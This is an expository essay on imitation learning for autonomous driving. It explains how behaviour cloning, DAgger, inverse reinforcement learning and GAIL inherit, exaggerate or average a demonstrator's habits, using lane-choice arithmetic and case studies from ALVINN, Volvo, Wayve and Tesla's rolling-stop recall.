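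Behaviour cloning avoids the problem because it copies $\pi$ without inferring what produced it. The problem returns when an engineer wants the learner to drop the demonstrator's bad habits and keep the good ones. Christiano thinks simple models of error can be good enough in narrow tasks, and gives driving from A to B as an example. That seems right for staying on the road and not hitting things, but it is less clear for lane choice or following distance, where sensible drivers differ.

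### Three drivers who make the same choices

In a small version of the lane problem, a car is in the right lane, and moving left would increase its acceleration by $g$ m/s². Driver A dislikes the left lane as much as losing 0.4 m/s² of acceleration, and always picks the option it prefers. Driver B cares only about acceleration but underestimates the gain by 0.4 m/s². Driver C's preferences are the opposite of Driver A's, and it always picks the option it likes less.

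| Driver | Reward for moving left (staying right counts as 0) | Decision rule | Moves left when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $g-0.4$ | Choose the higher reward | $g>0.4$ |
| B | $g$ | Subtract 0.4 from the reward for moving left, then choose the higher | $g>0.4$ |
| C | $0.4-g$ | Choose the lower reward | $g>0.4$ |

When the gain is 0.3, all three stay right. A is content to do so, but B would have liked the gain from moving left. A system meant to drive the way its owner wants should therefore stay right for A and move left for B, but recorded lane changes cannot show whether its owner is A or B, however many there are.

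One could give the driver a display showing the true speed of the left lane. If the driver then starts to move left at a gain of 0.3, this looks like B, whose misjudgement the display has corrected. But it could also be a version of A who dislikes the left lane only when there is no display. The recordings are consistent with this implausible preference, so we reject it because of what we believe about people. Mindermann and Armstrong call such beliefs normative assumptions and claim that some are always necessary.

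### Where the extra assumption can come from

The most common choice is to assume a model of the errors. In the standard one, a driver is noisily rational, meaning that better actions are more likely but not certain. For a driver who cares only about acceleration, the chance of moving left is

$$P(\text{left})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta g}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer random errors. If $g$ is 0.3, this is never below one half, whatever the value of $\beta$. Driver B never moves left at that gain, so no amount of noise can explain B's behaviour, and the method concludes that B likes the right lane. It handles the random errors in the first row of the earlier table and mistakes a systematic bias for a preference.

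A demonstrator's error can even help an observer learn what the demonstrator wants, if the observer assumes the right error. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about them. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Similarly, a careful driver stays behind a lorry when the gap is too small, whether or not they are in a hurry, while an over-optimistic driver who pulls out has shown that they are in a hurry.

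Another option is to learn a driver's errors from tasks whose goal is known. One might pay drivers to reach a certain exit as quickly as the law allows. If a driver still stays right at a gain of 0.3, that is an error by the standard of the task, and one can correct for it when the same person drives for their own purposes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated demonstrators in small grid mazes. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each also had a version with random noise. The researchers used 7,000 mazes with known rewards to train a neural network to model how a demonstrator plans, then used the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 other mazes. They scored the inferred rewards by how much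 of the maximum reward a perfect planner collects when it relies on them.

| How the method models the demonstrator's planning | Average over 12 demonstrators | Rational demonstrator | Rational demonstrator with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes rational | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network, assumes noisily rational | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Exact calculation, assumes rational | 72% | 98% | 9% |

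Learning the planner gave the best average. But the network only approximates a planner, so it scored 11 points lower than the exact calculation on the rational demonstrator. Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed for this reason. An exact model is best when it is right but close to useless when it is wrong, so using one is risky without knowing whether it is right.

They also tried to learn the planner and the rewards together, without any known rewards. This worked when the network started out as a rational planner, with average scores of about 85%. Without that start, two ways of training scored −4% and 3%. The method that scored 3% predicted the rational demonstrator's moves in new mazes better than any other, at 72% against 64% for the same training with the rational start. I find this the most persuasive result in the paper because it is a practical example of the impossibility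 argument, in which the method that best predicted the demonstrator's moves inferred nearly useless rewards.

All of these results come from mazes with artificial demonstrators. The method also requires a demonstrator to make the same errors in the known tasks as in the others. Shah and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, since people may have different habits for different tasks. For example, a driver probably watches the left lane more closely when paid for speed than on the way home from work.

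The remaining option is to ask people. Pan and colleagues' method can sort demonstrations into two groups without labels, but it may mistake the bad group for the good one, a problem much like the reversed twin. An expert can settle this by checking a few samples. The main experiments used five, and one worked about as well. So few samples are enough because the method assumes that all the demonstrators share just two underlying policies, one good and one bad. If a driver had twenty separate habits, an expert might have to judge each one.

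*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a hopeful case in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences teach an algorithm to tell them apart, and it can then make sense of everything people have written about the subject. In the gloomy case, biases and preferences are so entangled that the algorithm makes mistakes on anything the labels don't cover. A commenter on the post, Sammy Martin, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. A driver who always stays right might watch a recording of a car moving left at a gain of 0.3 and say that it did the sensible thing, which would suggest that staying right was an error. This comparison works only if the bias affects driving and judging differently, and a driver who misjudges the speed of the left lane while driving may well misjudge it in a video.

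### Reading the program

Scripted demonstrators have a large advantage over human ones because researchers can read and edit their code. They can set the lane constant to zero, run the program again, and see whether the car still keeps right. This test shows what causes the habit, but it may not show whether the habit is a mistake.

An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* gives a poker example in which Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money or to please him by losing. A program for Alice might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is high, while another might estimate her chance from Bob's manner and call if it is low. Both programs lead to the same action. Her motive seems clear from the code, but only if variables with names like "cards" and "win" mean what they appear to mean.

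The lane example is harder because A and B can share the same line of code. The rule "move left if the gain minus 0.4 is positive" could describe a driver who dislikes the left lane or one who underestimates the gain. A comment beside the number would help, such as "keep-right rule" or a note that someone had lowered the gain estimate by 0.4 because it was too high. Without such a comment, one has to work out what the programmer intended, and a programmer's wishes and mistakes are as hard to separate as a driver's.

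In practice it is often easier than that, because programmers write papers and answer questions. The alternating target speed in PDM-Lite was clearly a bug, since nobody would want a car to do that. The rule to drive at 72% of the speed limit looks arbitrary in the code, but Zimmerlin's account mentions the penalty for slow driving, so one can check the rule against that purpose. If a constant came from an older project, nobody may be left who knows what it was for. An engineer then has to decide what the demonstrator should do in that situation before calling the constant a mistake.

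## What imitation copies, in theory

An engineer can train a learner without deciding which of the demonstrator's constants are mistakes. The training objective then largely determines what happens to a habit, as a small example can show. Suppose a script repeatedly joins a three-lane motorway in a country that drives on the right. It settles in the right lane 80% of the time and in the middle lane 20%, although the middle lane is faster. The choice depends on something the learner can't see, perhaps a random number, so the situations look alike to it. The lane centres are 3.5 m apart.

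The table compares four learners with the script's recordings. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the learner gave to the lane the script took. The next column counts wrong lane predictions, and the last two measure the distance between the predicted and recorded positions. Lower is better throughout.

| Learner | Log loss | Wrong lane | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
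|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right lane 80%, middle lane 20%, at random | 0.50 | 32% | 3.92 m² | 1.12 m |
| Always the right lane | infinite | 20% | 2.45 m² | 0.70 m |
| Always 0.7 m left of the right lane's centre | infinite | 20% | 1.96 m² | 1.12 m |
| Always the middle lane | infinite | 80% | 9.80 m² | 2.80 m |

The learner in the last row drives fastest, and it has the worst or joint worst score in every column.

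### Copying and exaggerating

If the learner gives the right lane a probability $q$, its average log loss is

$$L(q) = -0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q).$$

The slope of the loss, $-0.8/q + 0.2/(1-q)$, is zero at $q=0.8$. Training therefore moves the learner towards the script's frequencies, whether $q$ starts above or below 0.8. A learner that took the middle lane 80% of the time would have a loss of 1.33, compared with 0.50 for one that matched the script.

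Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove a general version in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Minimising log loss amounts to estimating the probability of each possible drive under the demonstrator's policy. If the learner can represent that policy, the estimate approaches the truth as recordings accumulate. The proof holds for any demonstrator, good or bad. In the lane example, the estimate is typically off by about 4 percentage points after 100 independent choices and by about 0.4 after 10,000. More data brings the learner closer to 80%, which doesn't help someone who wants it to drive in the middle lane.

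A network trained this way outputs probabilities, which the car must use to choose a lane. Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities reproduces the 80/20 split. But a car that acts at random is awkward to test, so engineers often have it take the most probable action. It then drives in the right-hand lane 100% of the time, up from 80% in the demonstrations. Training that minimises the number of wrong predictions has the same result, because always predicting the right-hand lane is wrong 20% of the time, while guessing in proportion is wrong 32% of the time.

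Suppose the right lane is 30 seconds slower on this stretch. The script picks it 80% of the time and loses 24 seconds on average, while the exaggerating learner always picks it and loses 30. If the script had picked the faster lane 80% of the time, it would have lost 6 seconds on average and the learner would have lost none. Always taking the demonstrator's most probable action therefore removes its occasional errors but makes its frequent ones more frequent.

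Exaggeration can also be harmless. Syed and Schapire's *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* describes an optimal demonstrator that chooses between two actions at random. A learner that always takes one of them disagrees with the demonstrator at least half the time but loses no reward, because both actions must be optimal. The paper also bounds the loss for any demonstrator. If the learner disagrees at a rate of $\varepsilon$ over a drive of $T$ decisions, it earns at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,T^2 R$ less than the demonstrator, where $R$ is the largest reward for a single decision. At a rate of 20%, this is more than a drive of two or more decisions could lose, so the bound is no use for a habit this mixed.

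### Averaging

Now let the learner predict a lateral position $y$ in metres, measured from the right lane's centre towards the middle lane. The average squared error is

$$0.8\,y^2 + 0.2\,(y-3.5)^2,$$

which is smallest at $y = 0.2\times 3.5 = 0.7$ m. A car 1.8 m wide would then have 15 cm between its side and the lane marking. If the script had split its choices evenly, the learner would drive along the marking itself. The script never does either of these things, so this is a new fault, made out of two acceptable ways of driving.

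The same arithmetic is welcome when the recordings differ only by noise, but squared error cannot distinguish noise from a choice between two lanes.

Absolute error, which many newer systems use, is smallest at the median of the recorded positions. If 80% of those positions are at the right lane's centre, the median is there too, so minimising absolute error exaggerates the demonstrators' preference for that lane, whereas minimising squared error averages the positions. With an even split, every position between the two lane centres gives the same absolute error, and the outcome depends on incidental details of training.

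Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, gives the example of a demonstrator that swerves left around a tree half the time and right the other half. The learner steers between the two and hits the tree. Swamy attributes this to Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference between distributions that log loss minimises. This explanation holds only if the learner's predicted distribution can have just one peak. For a normal distribution of fixed width, minimising log loss is the same as minimising squared error, so the learner predicts the average of left and right. A learner that can assign separate probabilities to left and right will reproduce both swerves.

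Letting the learner adjust the width of a single normal distribution doesn't solve the problem. In the lane example, the best fit has its centre at 0.7 m and a standard deviation of 1.4 m. About 38% of positions drawn from it would put a 1.8 m wide car across the marking between the two lanes.

### Predicting several paths

The usual cure is to have the network output several paths, each with a weight. For lateral position this can be written as

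$$p(y) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathcal{N}(y;\,\mu_k,\sigma^2),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the position of path $k$, $w_k$ is its weight and $\sigma$ is a width. Suppose two paths start training at 1 m and 2.5 m with equal weights and a width of 0.5 m. For a recording at 3.5 m, the formula makes the nearer path about 36,000 times more likely to be the source, so nearly all of the correction goes to that path. Recordings at 0 m pull on the other. The paths move to the two lane centres, and their weights settle at 0.8 and 0.2.

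This doesn't always work. Both paths can end up in the same lane, and if the demonstrator has more distinct habits than the network has paths, the network will still average some of them. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats averaging as a separate problem from poor fit and covariate shift, and the methods for each can be combined.

Even when the model predicts the paths perfectly, the car has to choose one. It will use the right lane every time if it takes the path with the largest weight, and 80% of the time if it samples paths by weight. The faster lane is now available as a separate path, but its weight only reflects how often the script used it. To choose it more often, the car needs another criterion, such as travel time.

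### How far the learner can fall behind

So far the example has one decision, and covariate shift needs many. The standard results bound the learner's total cost over a drive of $T$ decisions, where each decision costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the basic result for behaviour cloning. If $\varepsilon$ is the learner's average error in situations from the demonstrator's own drives, then

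$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

$J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's. The extra cost can grow with the square of $T$ because the first mistake can come at any of the drive's $T$ decisions, and in the worst case it spoils all the decisions after it. With 100 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost can be as high as 10. If each mistake affected only one decision, it would be 0.1. Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$.

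For DAgger the corresponding bound is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected over $N$ rounds. The constant $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator drives from then on. If the mistake is a small drift that the demonstrator corrects within a few decisions, $u$ is small. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ if even a perfect driver cannot undo the damage, as after a missed motorway exit or a crash. In that case DAgger's bound is no better than the one for cloning.

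The guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in line with $uT$, and the version above assumes unlimited samples in each round. The loss must be strongly convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks, though Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning notes that the method works well without strong convexity. The guarantee covers some policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last. $\varepsilon_N$ may also be large, because the learner now has to fit the demonstrator's answers in much more varied situations.

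### Recent refinements

Foster and colleagues found that cloning with log loss can do much better than the square suggests. Take a demonstrator that always acts the same way in the same situation. Until the first moment at which the learner would act differently, the two produce identical drives. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, and the demonstrator's recordings are enough to estimate it. If the total reward of a drive lies between 0 and $R$, the learner loses at most $R$ times that chance. With $n$ recorded drives and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, this gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a loss of at most

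$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$T$ appears only if $R$ grows with the length of the drive, and then the growth is linear. In this setting DAgger cannot improve on the worst case without further assumptions. The result requires that the demonstrator's policy be among the learner's candidate policies and that the learner use one set of weights throughout the drive, as practically all driving networks do. The first requirement is doubtful, because a demonstrator that acts on privileged information may have no counterpart among policies that see only a camera image. DAgger's advantage in driving experiments therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

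A demonstrator that acts at random is harder to copy. Foster and colleagues show that the gap then shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many drives. The size of this slower term depends on how much the demonstrator's possible actions differ in value. If both lanes were equally fast, the term would vanish. In the example they differ by 30 seconds, so the term remains and the script is harder to match.

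The worst case is harsher for continuous actions such as steering. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) discusses a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that, for some simple kinds of policy, minimising the distance to the demonstrator's action can let errors grow exponentially. If the system is stable and the learner's policy is suitably smooth, the growth is only linear. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) separates the learner's mismatch on the demonstrator's own path from how much the dynamics amplify it, which is proportional to $(e^{\beta t}-1)/\beta$. With a growth rate $\beta$ of 0.5 per second, that factor is about 3 after two seconds and 295 after ten. This amplification may explain why, in Gao and colleagues' tests, a similar small error did little harm on a straight road but a lot inside a junction.

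### The demonstrator's bias stays in the baseline

All of these results compare the learner with the demonstrator. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero in the first bound leaves $J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)$. Since $J(\pi^*)$ includes the time the script wastes in the right lane, a perfect copy of the script has a gap of zero but still loses 24 seconds.

Under the bounds, the learner can still do better than the script. A learner that always took the middle lane would beat it by 24 seconds. But that learner would disagree with 80% of the recordings, and training reduces disagreement, so it doesn't push the learner toward that behavior.

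DAgger usually makes the habit more thorough. Suppose the learner strays into the left lane, which the script never uses. Plain cloning has no recordings from there, so the learner's behaviour is anyone's guess. DAgger asks the script, which answers that the car should move right, and the preference now covers a third lane. The labels can also bring back the averaging problem. Swamy describes a simulated drone flying through a forest, with a demonstrator that avoided trees in many different ways. DAgger fitted the mean of its answers and the drone crashed into the first tree. A variant in which a second network chose the loss, looking for whatever still distinguished the learner from the demonstrator, learned to swerve. (Another variant replaces the demonstrator's action with an estimate of how costly each mistake would be, which changes what the learner is aiming at.)

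### Feature matching

Inverse reinforcement learning looks more promising, because it tries to find what the demonstrator wants. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. In driving, a feature might be whether the car has just collided, or whether it is in the middle lane. The weights $w$ are unknown. A policy's feature expectations are

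$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big],$$

which is how much of each feature the policy collects over a drive, with later moments counting less because $\gamma$ is below 1. The policy's total reward is then simply $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. So if the learner's feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$, its reward is within $\epsilon$ too, for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The learner can match the demonstrator's performance without anyone knowing what the weights are.

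The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights for which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is at most $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Compute its feature expectations and go back to step 2.

Suppose the features in the lane example are the shares of time spent in the right and middle lanes, so the script's values are (0.8, 0.2). The algorithm starts with a policy that always keeps right, at (1, 0). The weights that most favour the script over this policy reward the middle lane and penalise the right. Reinforcement learning with these weights returns a policy that always takes the middle lane, at (0, 1). The script lies on the line between the two policies, so no weights make it better than both, and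 the algorithm stops. To match the script, the learner chooses between the policies at random at the start of each drive, with an 80% chance of using the right-lane policy.

The algorithm reproduces the preference because its guarantee has to hold for every possible $w$. The demonstrator might love the right lane, and a learner that always took the middle would do badly by that person's weights. Only matching the demonstrator's own frequencies is safe for all weights. Adding speed as a feature doesn't remove this constraint, because the learner would then have to match the script's average speed as well.

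As one solution, Abbeel and Ng suggest letting a person test the policies the algorithm found and pick one. Here, those policies would include the always-middle policy, and the person could see that it is faster. The algorithm produces this better driver as a by-product, but someone who knows what good driving is has to choose it.

### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning on the result, reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy measure. This measure records how often a policy brings about each combination of situation and action. Because each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, the learner copies the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, including its lane habit.

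Some methods train the learner only to do as well as possible, relative to the demonstrator, on a restricted set of costs, so it need not copy the demonstrator exactly. If delay is the only cost in the set, the learner does best by always taking the middle lane. Ho and Ermon consider such departures from the demonstrator's behavior a weakness because they want faithful imitation. The departures are useful for removing a habit, but an engineer who relies on them this way assumes in advance that nobody cares about the lane for its own sake.

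Their own method, GAIL, matches occupancy measures without computing a reward first. The learner drives in a simulator, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the learner's moments from the demonstrator's. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy to make the learner's moments harder to tell apart from the demonstrator's, and the two steps alternate. If the demonstrator spends 80% of its time in the right lane and 20% in the middle lane, while the learner currently splits its time evenly, a moment in the right lane comes from the learner with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or 38%. For the middle lane, the probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. Because middle-lane driving is easier to identify as the learner's, the policy shifts toward the right lane, regardless of travel time, until both probabilities reach 50% at an 80/20 split.

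GAIL deals with covariate shift because it compares whole drives, including the learner's own. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) prove in *Of Moments and Matching* that for methods of this kind, the gap between the learner and the demonstrator grows at most linearly with $T$. In Ho and Ermon's tests, a simulated humanoid trained with GAIL matched the demonstrator's performance with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of that performance. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures imitation by the difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's distributions of drives, and treats recovering the reward as a separate question.

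### When a bias weakens

Copies are rarely exact, and some of the differences weaken a habit. One cause of these differences is limited network capacity. Suppose the script keeps right 95% of the time in heavy traffic and 65% in light traffic, and both are equally common. A network too small to use the difference in traffic will predict 80% for each. The habit becomes weaker in heavy traffic and stronger in light traffic, but its average stays the same. If the car always takes the most probable lane, it will keep right in both kinds of traffic, just as it would with an exact copy.

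Regularisation, which means adding a term to the objective that discourages extreme solutions, can lower the average itself. GAIL has an optional term that rewards randomness, with a strength $\lambda$. If the lane is treated as a single choice, the right lane's share falls from 80% to about 76% at $\lambda=0.1$ and to about 61% at $\lambda=1$. It never falls below half, because the term favours an even split regardless of which lane is faster. The effect is tiny at realistic settings. Ho and Ermon used the term on only one of their tasks, where a value of 0.001 helped.

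*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which random errors can cancel. In its model, noise replaces a clean demonstrator's action with probability $\eta$. This is a serious problem in long recordings, even if the noise is harmless on average. With errors on 20% of decisions, only about one in a thousand recordings of 31 decisions is free of errors. The paper proves that, for offline training, the number of recordings needed to match the clean demonstrator can grow exponentially with their length. It helps if the learner takes its most probable action and asks the noisy demonstrator about the situations that result, because one bad answer then no longer spoils the rest of the drive. In a test on adding 31 numbers with 20% noise, networks trained this way became perfectly accurate, while cloning learned nothing.

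When the noise is unknown, Sriraman and colleagues need a further condition. Let $\rho$ be the largest share of the noise that can fall on any single action. The clean action has a probability of at least $1-\eta$ and a wrong one at most $\eta\rho$, so the clean action is the most probable if $\eta(1+\rho)<1$. This condition is easily met when errors are spread over many actions. Suppose, though, that the middle lane is the script's "clean" choice and the right lane is its error. Then $\eta$ is 0.8 and all of the noise falls on one action, so $\eta(1+\rho)$ is 1.6 and the condition fails. A method that relies on it would treat the right lane as the clean choice and discard the middle lane as noise.

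Mixing demonstrators can help where more data from one of them does not, but the result again depends on the objective. If an equal number of recordings is added from a second driver who always takes the middle lane, the combined data is 40% right lane and 60% middle. A learner trained with log loss reproduces those shares. Choosing the most probable action now puts the car in the middle lane every time, as it does whenever the second driver supplies more than 37.5% of the data. Training with squared error places the car 2.1 m from the right lane's centre, 35 cm past the marking, so it straddles the two lanes. If the learner can tell the drivers apart, perhaps because they drove in different towns, it can learn to keep right in one town and take the middle lane in the other.

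## Inherited habits of lane choice, steering and stopping

Abbeel and Ng tested feature matching on lane habits in the paper that introduced the method. In their simulated three-lane highway, the learner's car always drives at 25 m/s (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic. It can't brake, but it can steer into any lane or drive off the road on either side. Leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a collision.

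The reward could depend on 15 features. Five gave the car's position: one of the three lanes, or off the road on either side. The other ten gave the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, in car lengths, with zero meaning a collision. One of the two researchers then drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which produced 1,200 recorded moments per style:

- **Nice:** avoid collisions above all, and otherwise prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to the verge.
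- **Nasty:** hit as many cars as possible.
- **Right lane nice:** keep to the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting anyone.
- **Right lane nasty:** drive off the road on the right, and come back to hit cars in the right lane.
- **Middle lane:** stay in the middle lane and ignore everyone else.

The table gives the share of time in each position, with the demonstrator's figure first and the learner's second. Neither spent any noticeable time off the road on the left.

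| Style | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off the road, right | In collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 13% → 9% | 20% → 23% | 60% → 60% | 7% → 8% | 0% → 0% |
| Nasty | 6% → 10% | 47% → 32% | 47% → 58% | 0% → 0% | 12% → 13% |
| Right lane nice | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 71% → 74% | 29% → 26% | 0% → 0% |
| Right lane nasty | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 29% → 27% | 71% → 73% | 6% → 6% |
| Middle lane | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6% → 5% |

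Only the demonstration changed, while the road, the features and the algorithm stayed the same, so the lane habit clearly came from the demonstrator. The worst match was in the nasty style, where the lane was only a means of reaching other cars. There the learner spent 15 percentage points less time in the middle lane than the demonstrator but hit cars slightly more often.

The result is less impressive than it looks in the table. Lane position was among the features, so the algorithm was built to match these numbers, and a person chose the final policy by looking through the candidates from 30 rounds. Each style had one recording. The demonstrator's figures for the two right-lane styles are also the same two percentages in reverse order (70.58% and 29.08%, then 29.08% and 70.58%). Two separate drives are unlikely to produce this, so one row may contain a copying error.

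### Too much straight road

A network trained on camera images has to learn which visual features correlate with the driver's steering, because it isn't given a lane feature. Which features it learns depends heavily on the roads the driver took.

ALVINN, Pomerleau's network from the late 1980s, reduced each image to 30 by 32 pixels and chose among 30 steering directions. It first learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes. If the drawn roads curved less than the real one, it had trouble with sharp bends. Pomerleau then switched to training it live, while a person drove the van at about 4 mph for five minutes. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau explains that if the network trained only on the latest images, a long straight stretch would make it lose its ability to handle bends and learn to "always steer straight ahead". This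 fault comes from the mix of situations in the training images rather than from a bad habit of the driver, since everyone steers straight on a straight road.

His correction had two parts. First, software shifted each image sideways in steps of 25 cm to make 14 more views, each with steering adjusted to bring the van back. Second, the network trained on a store of 200 examples, in which each new batch of 15 replaced 15 old ones. Ten of those were the examples with the lowest error, mostly views of straight road that the network had already learned to handle. The other five were chosen at random. Removing only low-error examples would have filled the store with examples the network could not fit, including moments when the driver had briefly steered the wrong way.

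A variant in Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* replaced old examples that had nearly the same steering direction as the new ones, so new views of straight road mostly replaced old views of straight road. Neither paper gives error rates with and without the correction.

In the second paper, ALVINN learned to drive along a poorly marked dirt road with a ditch on its right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back. Pomerleau examined the network and found that it had only weak detectors for the road and relied mainly on the ditch, which was now on the left. The demonstrator was the same and only the direction of travel had changed, so this unplanned test shows that the network had picked up a feature of the recordings rather than a habit of the person driving.

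Later systems rebalanced whole datasets. Innocenti, Lindén and colleagues at Volvo started with about 2.5 million pairs of image and steering angle from drives across Europe (*Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance*, 2017). They sorted the angles into 18,000 narrow bins and kept at most 10,000 pairs per bin, which left 1.4 million.

Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, kept every frame and changed how much it counted. They worked at Wayve, a London company, with about 30 hours of city driving. The weight of a frame in steering bin $j$ is the bin's share of the steering range divided by its share of the frames:

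$$w_j=\frac{d_j/D}{n_j/n}.$$

Here $d_j$ is the width of the bin, $D$ is the width of the steering range, $n_j$ is the number of frames in the bin, and $n$ is the total number of frames. The researchers chose the bin edges so that width times number of frames is the same for every bin. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1, and 950 of 1,150 frames lie in a bin 0.1 wide around straight ahead, with 100 frames in each of the two wide bins on either side. A straight frame then gets a weight of 0.06 and a turning frame gets 5.5, about 90 times as much. The weighting reduces straight driving from 83% of the total weight to 5%. The researchers then did the same for speed within each steering bin.

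Rebalancing the examples has drawbacks. In a doctoral student's log, RoboticsLabURJC's *Week 22* (2026), discarding common examples removed useful ones, while duplicating rare examples led to weaker turns. No method was consistently best, though the student tested only one stretch of road.

Current models have the same problem, with braking as the rare event. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gave recorded moments up to 15 times the normal weight if the driver braked hard, slowed markedly or pulled away from a standstill. It also made the network report the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. In open-loop tests, the two changes together slightly lowered the share of red lights at which the planned path overshot the line, from 7.3% to 6.8%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The reporting task seems to be responsible for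 that rise, because the rate was 4.0% with that task alone.

None of these methods changes what the demonstrator did in a given situation. If a driver cuts every sharp bend, giving sharp bends 90 times the weight teaches the learner to cut them more reliably. Rebalancing can therefore help to find the source of a fault. A fault that shrinks after rebalancing probably came from the mix of situations in the data, while one that persists or grows may well have come from the driver.

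### Cutting corners

The Volvo learner cut some of the sharper turns. Innocenti and colleagues tested it on simulated copies of about 84 km of Swedish roads, with a measure that penalised the car for coming within about 40 cm of a lane marking. The car was well placed about 99% of the time, and cutting those turns accounted for the remaining 1%.

The source of the corner cutting is unknown. The network may have learned it from the human drivers, since people often cut corners, but Innocenti and colleagues did not report where in the lane their drivers sat in such bends, and they had no second group of drivers for comparison. A network that starts turning too early when a bend appears ahead would also cut inside, whatever the drivers had done. A shortage of sharp turns in the training data is not an obvious explanation, because a car that steers too little runs wide. Checking the drivers'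 own lane positions in sharp bends would have helped to identify the source.

The same learner also steered jerkily, a fault that is easier to trace. A simulated car that followed the lane centre exactly was almost five times as comfortable, as measured by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The network chose a steering angle from each image separately, without using its previous output, so it kept switching between angles. Smoothing its successive outputs helped a great deal. Human drivers don't jitter like that, so the fault came from the model.

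Wayve's experiment comes closer to isolating a cause. Its eight drivers chose their own routes and were not told how to drive. A model with one forward camera often cut the near-side kerb when turning, and sometimes drove straight past a narrow side road it should have taken. A second model, trained on the same drives but with additional cameras facing left and right, left much more room at the kerb and mostly took the side roads. Since both models learned from the same drivers, the kerb-cutting can't simply be the drivers' habit. The kerb left the first model's camera view during the turn, while the drivers could still see it.

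This comparison changes the model, not the demonstrator, and the evidence is partly impressionistic because Hawke and colleagues describe the difference at the kerb without counting it. The overall success rates for turns were about the same with one camera as with three, at 74% and 70% for left turns and 87% and 86% for right turns. Even so, someone who had watched only the one-camera car might have concluded that it had learned from careless drivers.

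### Rolling through stop signs

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, has rolled through stop signs under two different kinds of software, but only the later kind can provide evidence about imitation.

The earlier case was a programmed feature called "rolling stop", which Tesla introduced in a software release of October 2020. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, the feature let the car pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the owner had switched it on, no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists were near, visibility was good enough, and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise the car stopped completely. Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable the feature in 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew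 of no crashes. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there had been no safety issues because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only with a clear view.

The Tesla rolled through stop signs because its software contained explicit conditions and a speed limit for doing so, much like the constants in a scripted demonstrator. Tesla could remove the behaviour by switching off the function. The idea may have come from human drivers, who also roll through stop signs.

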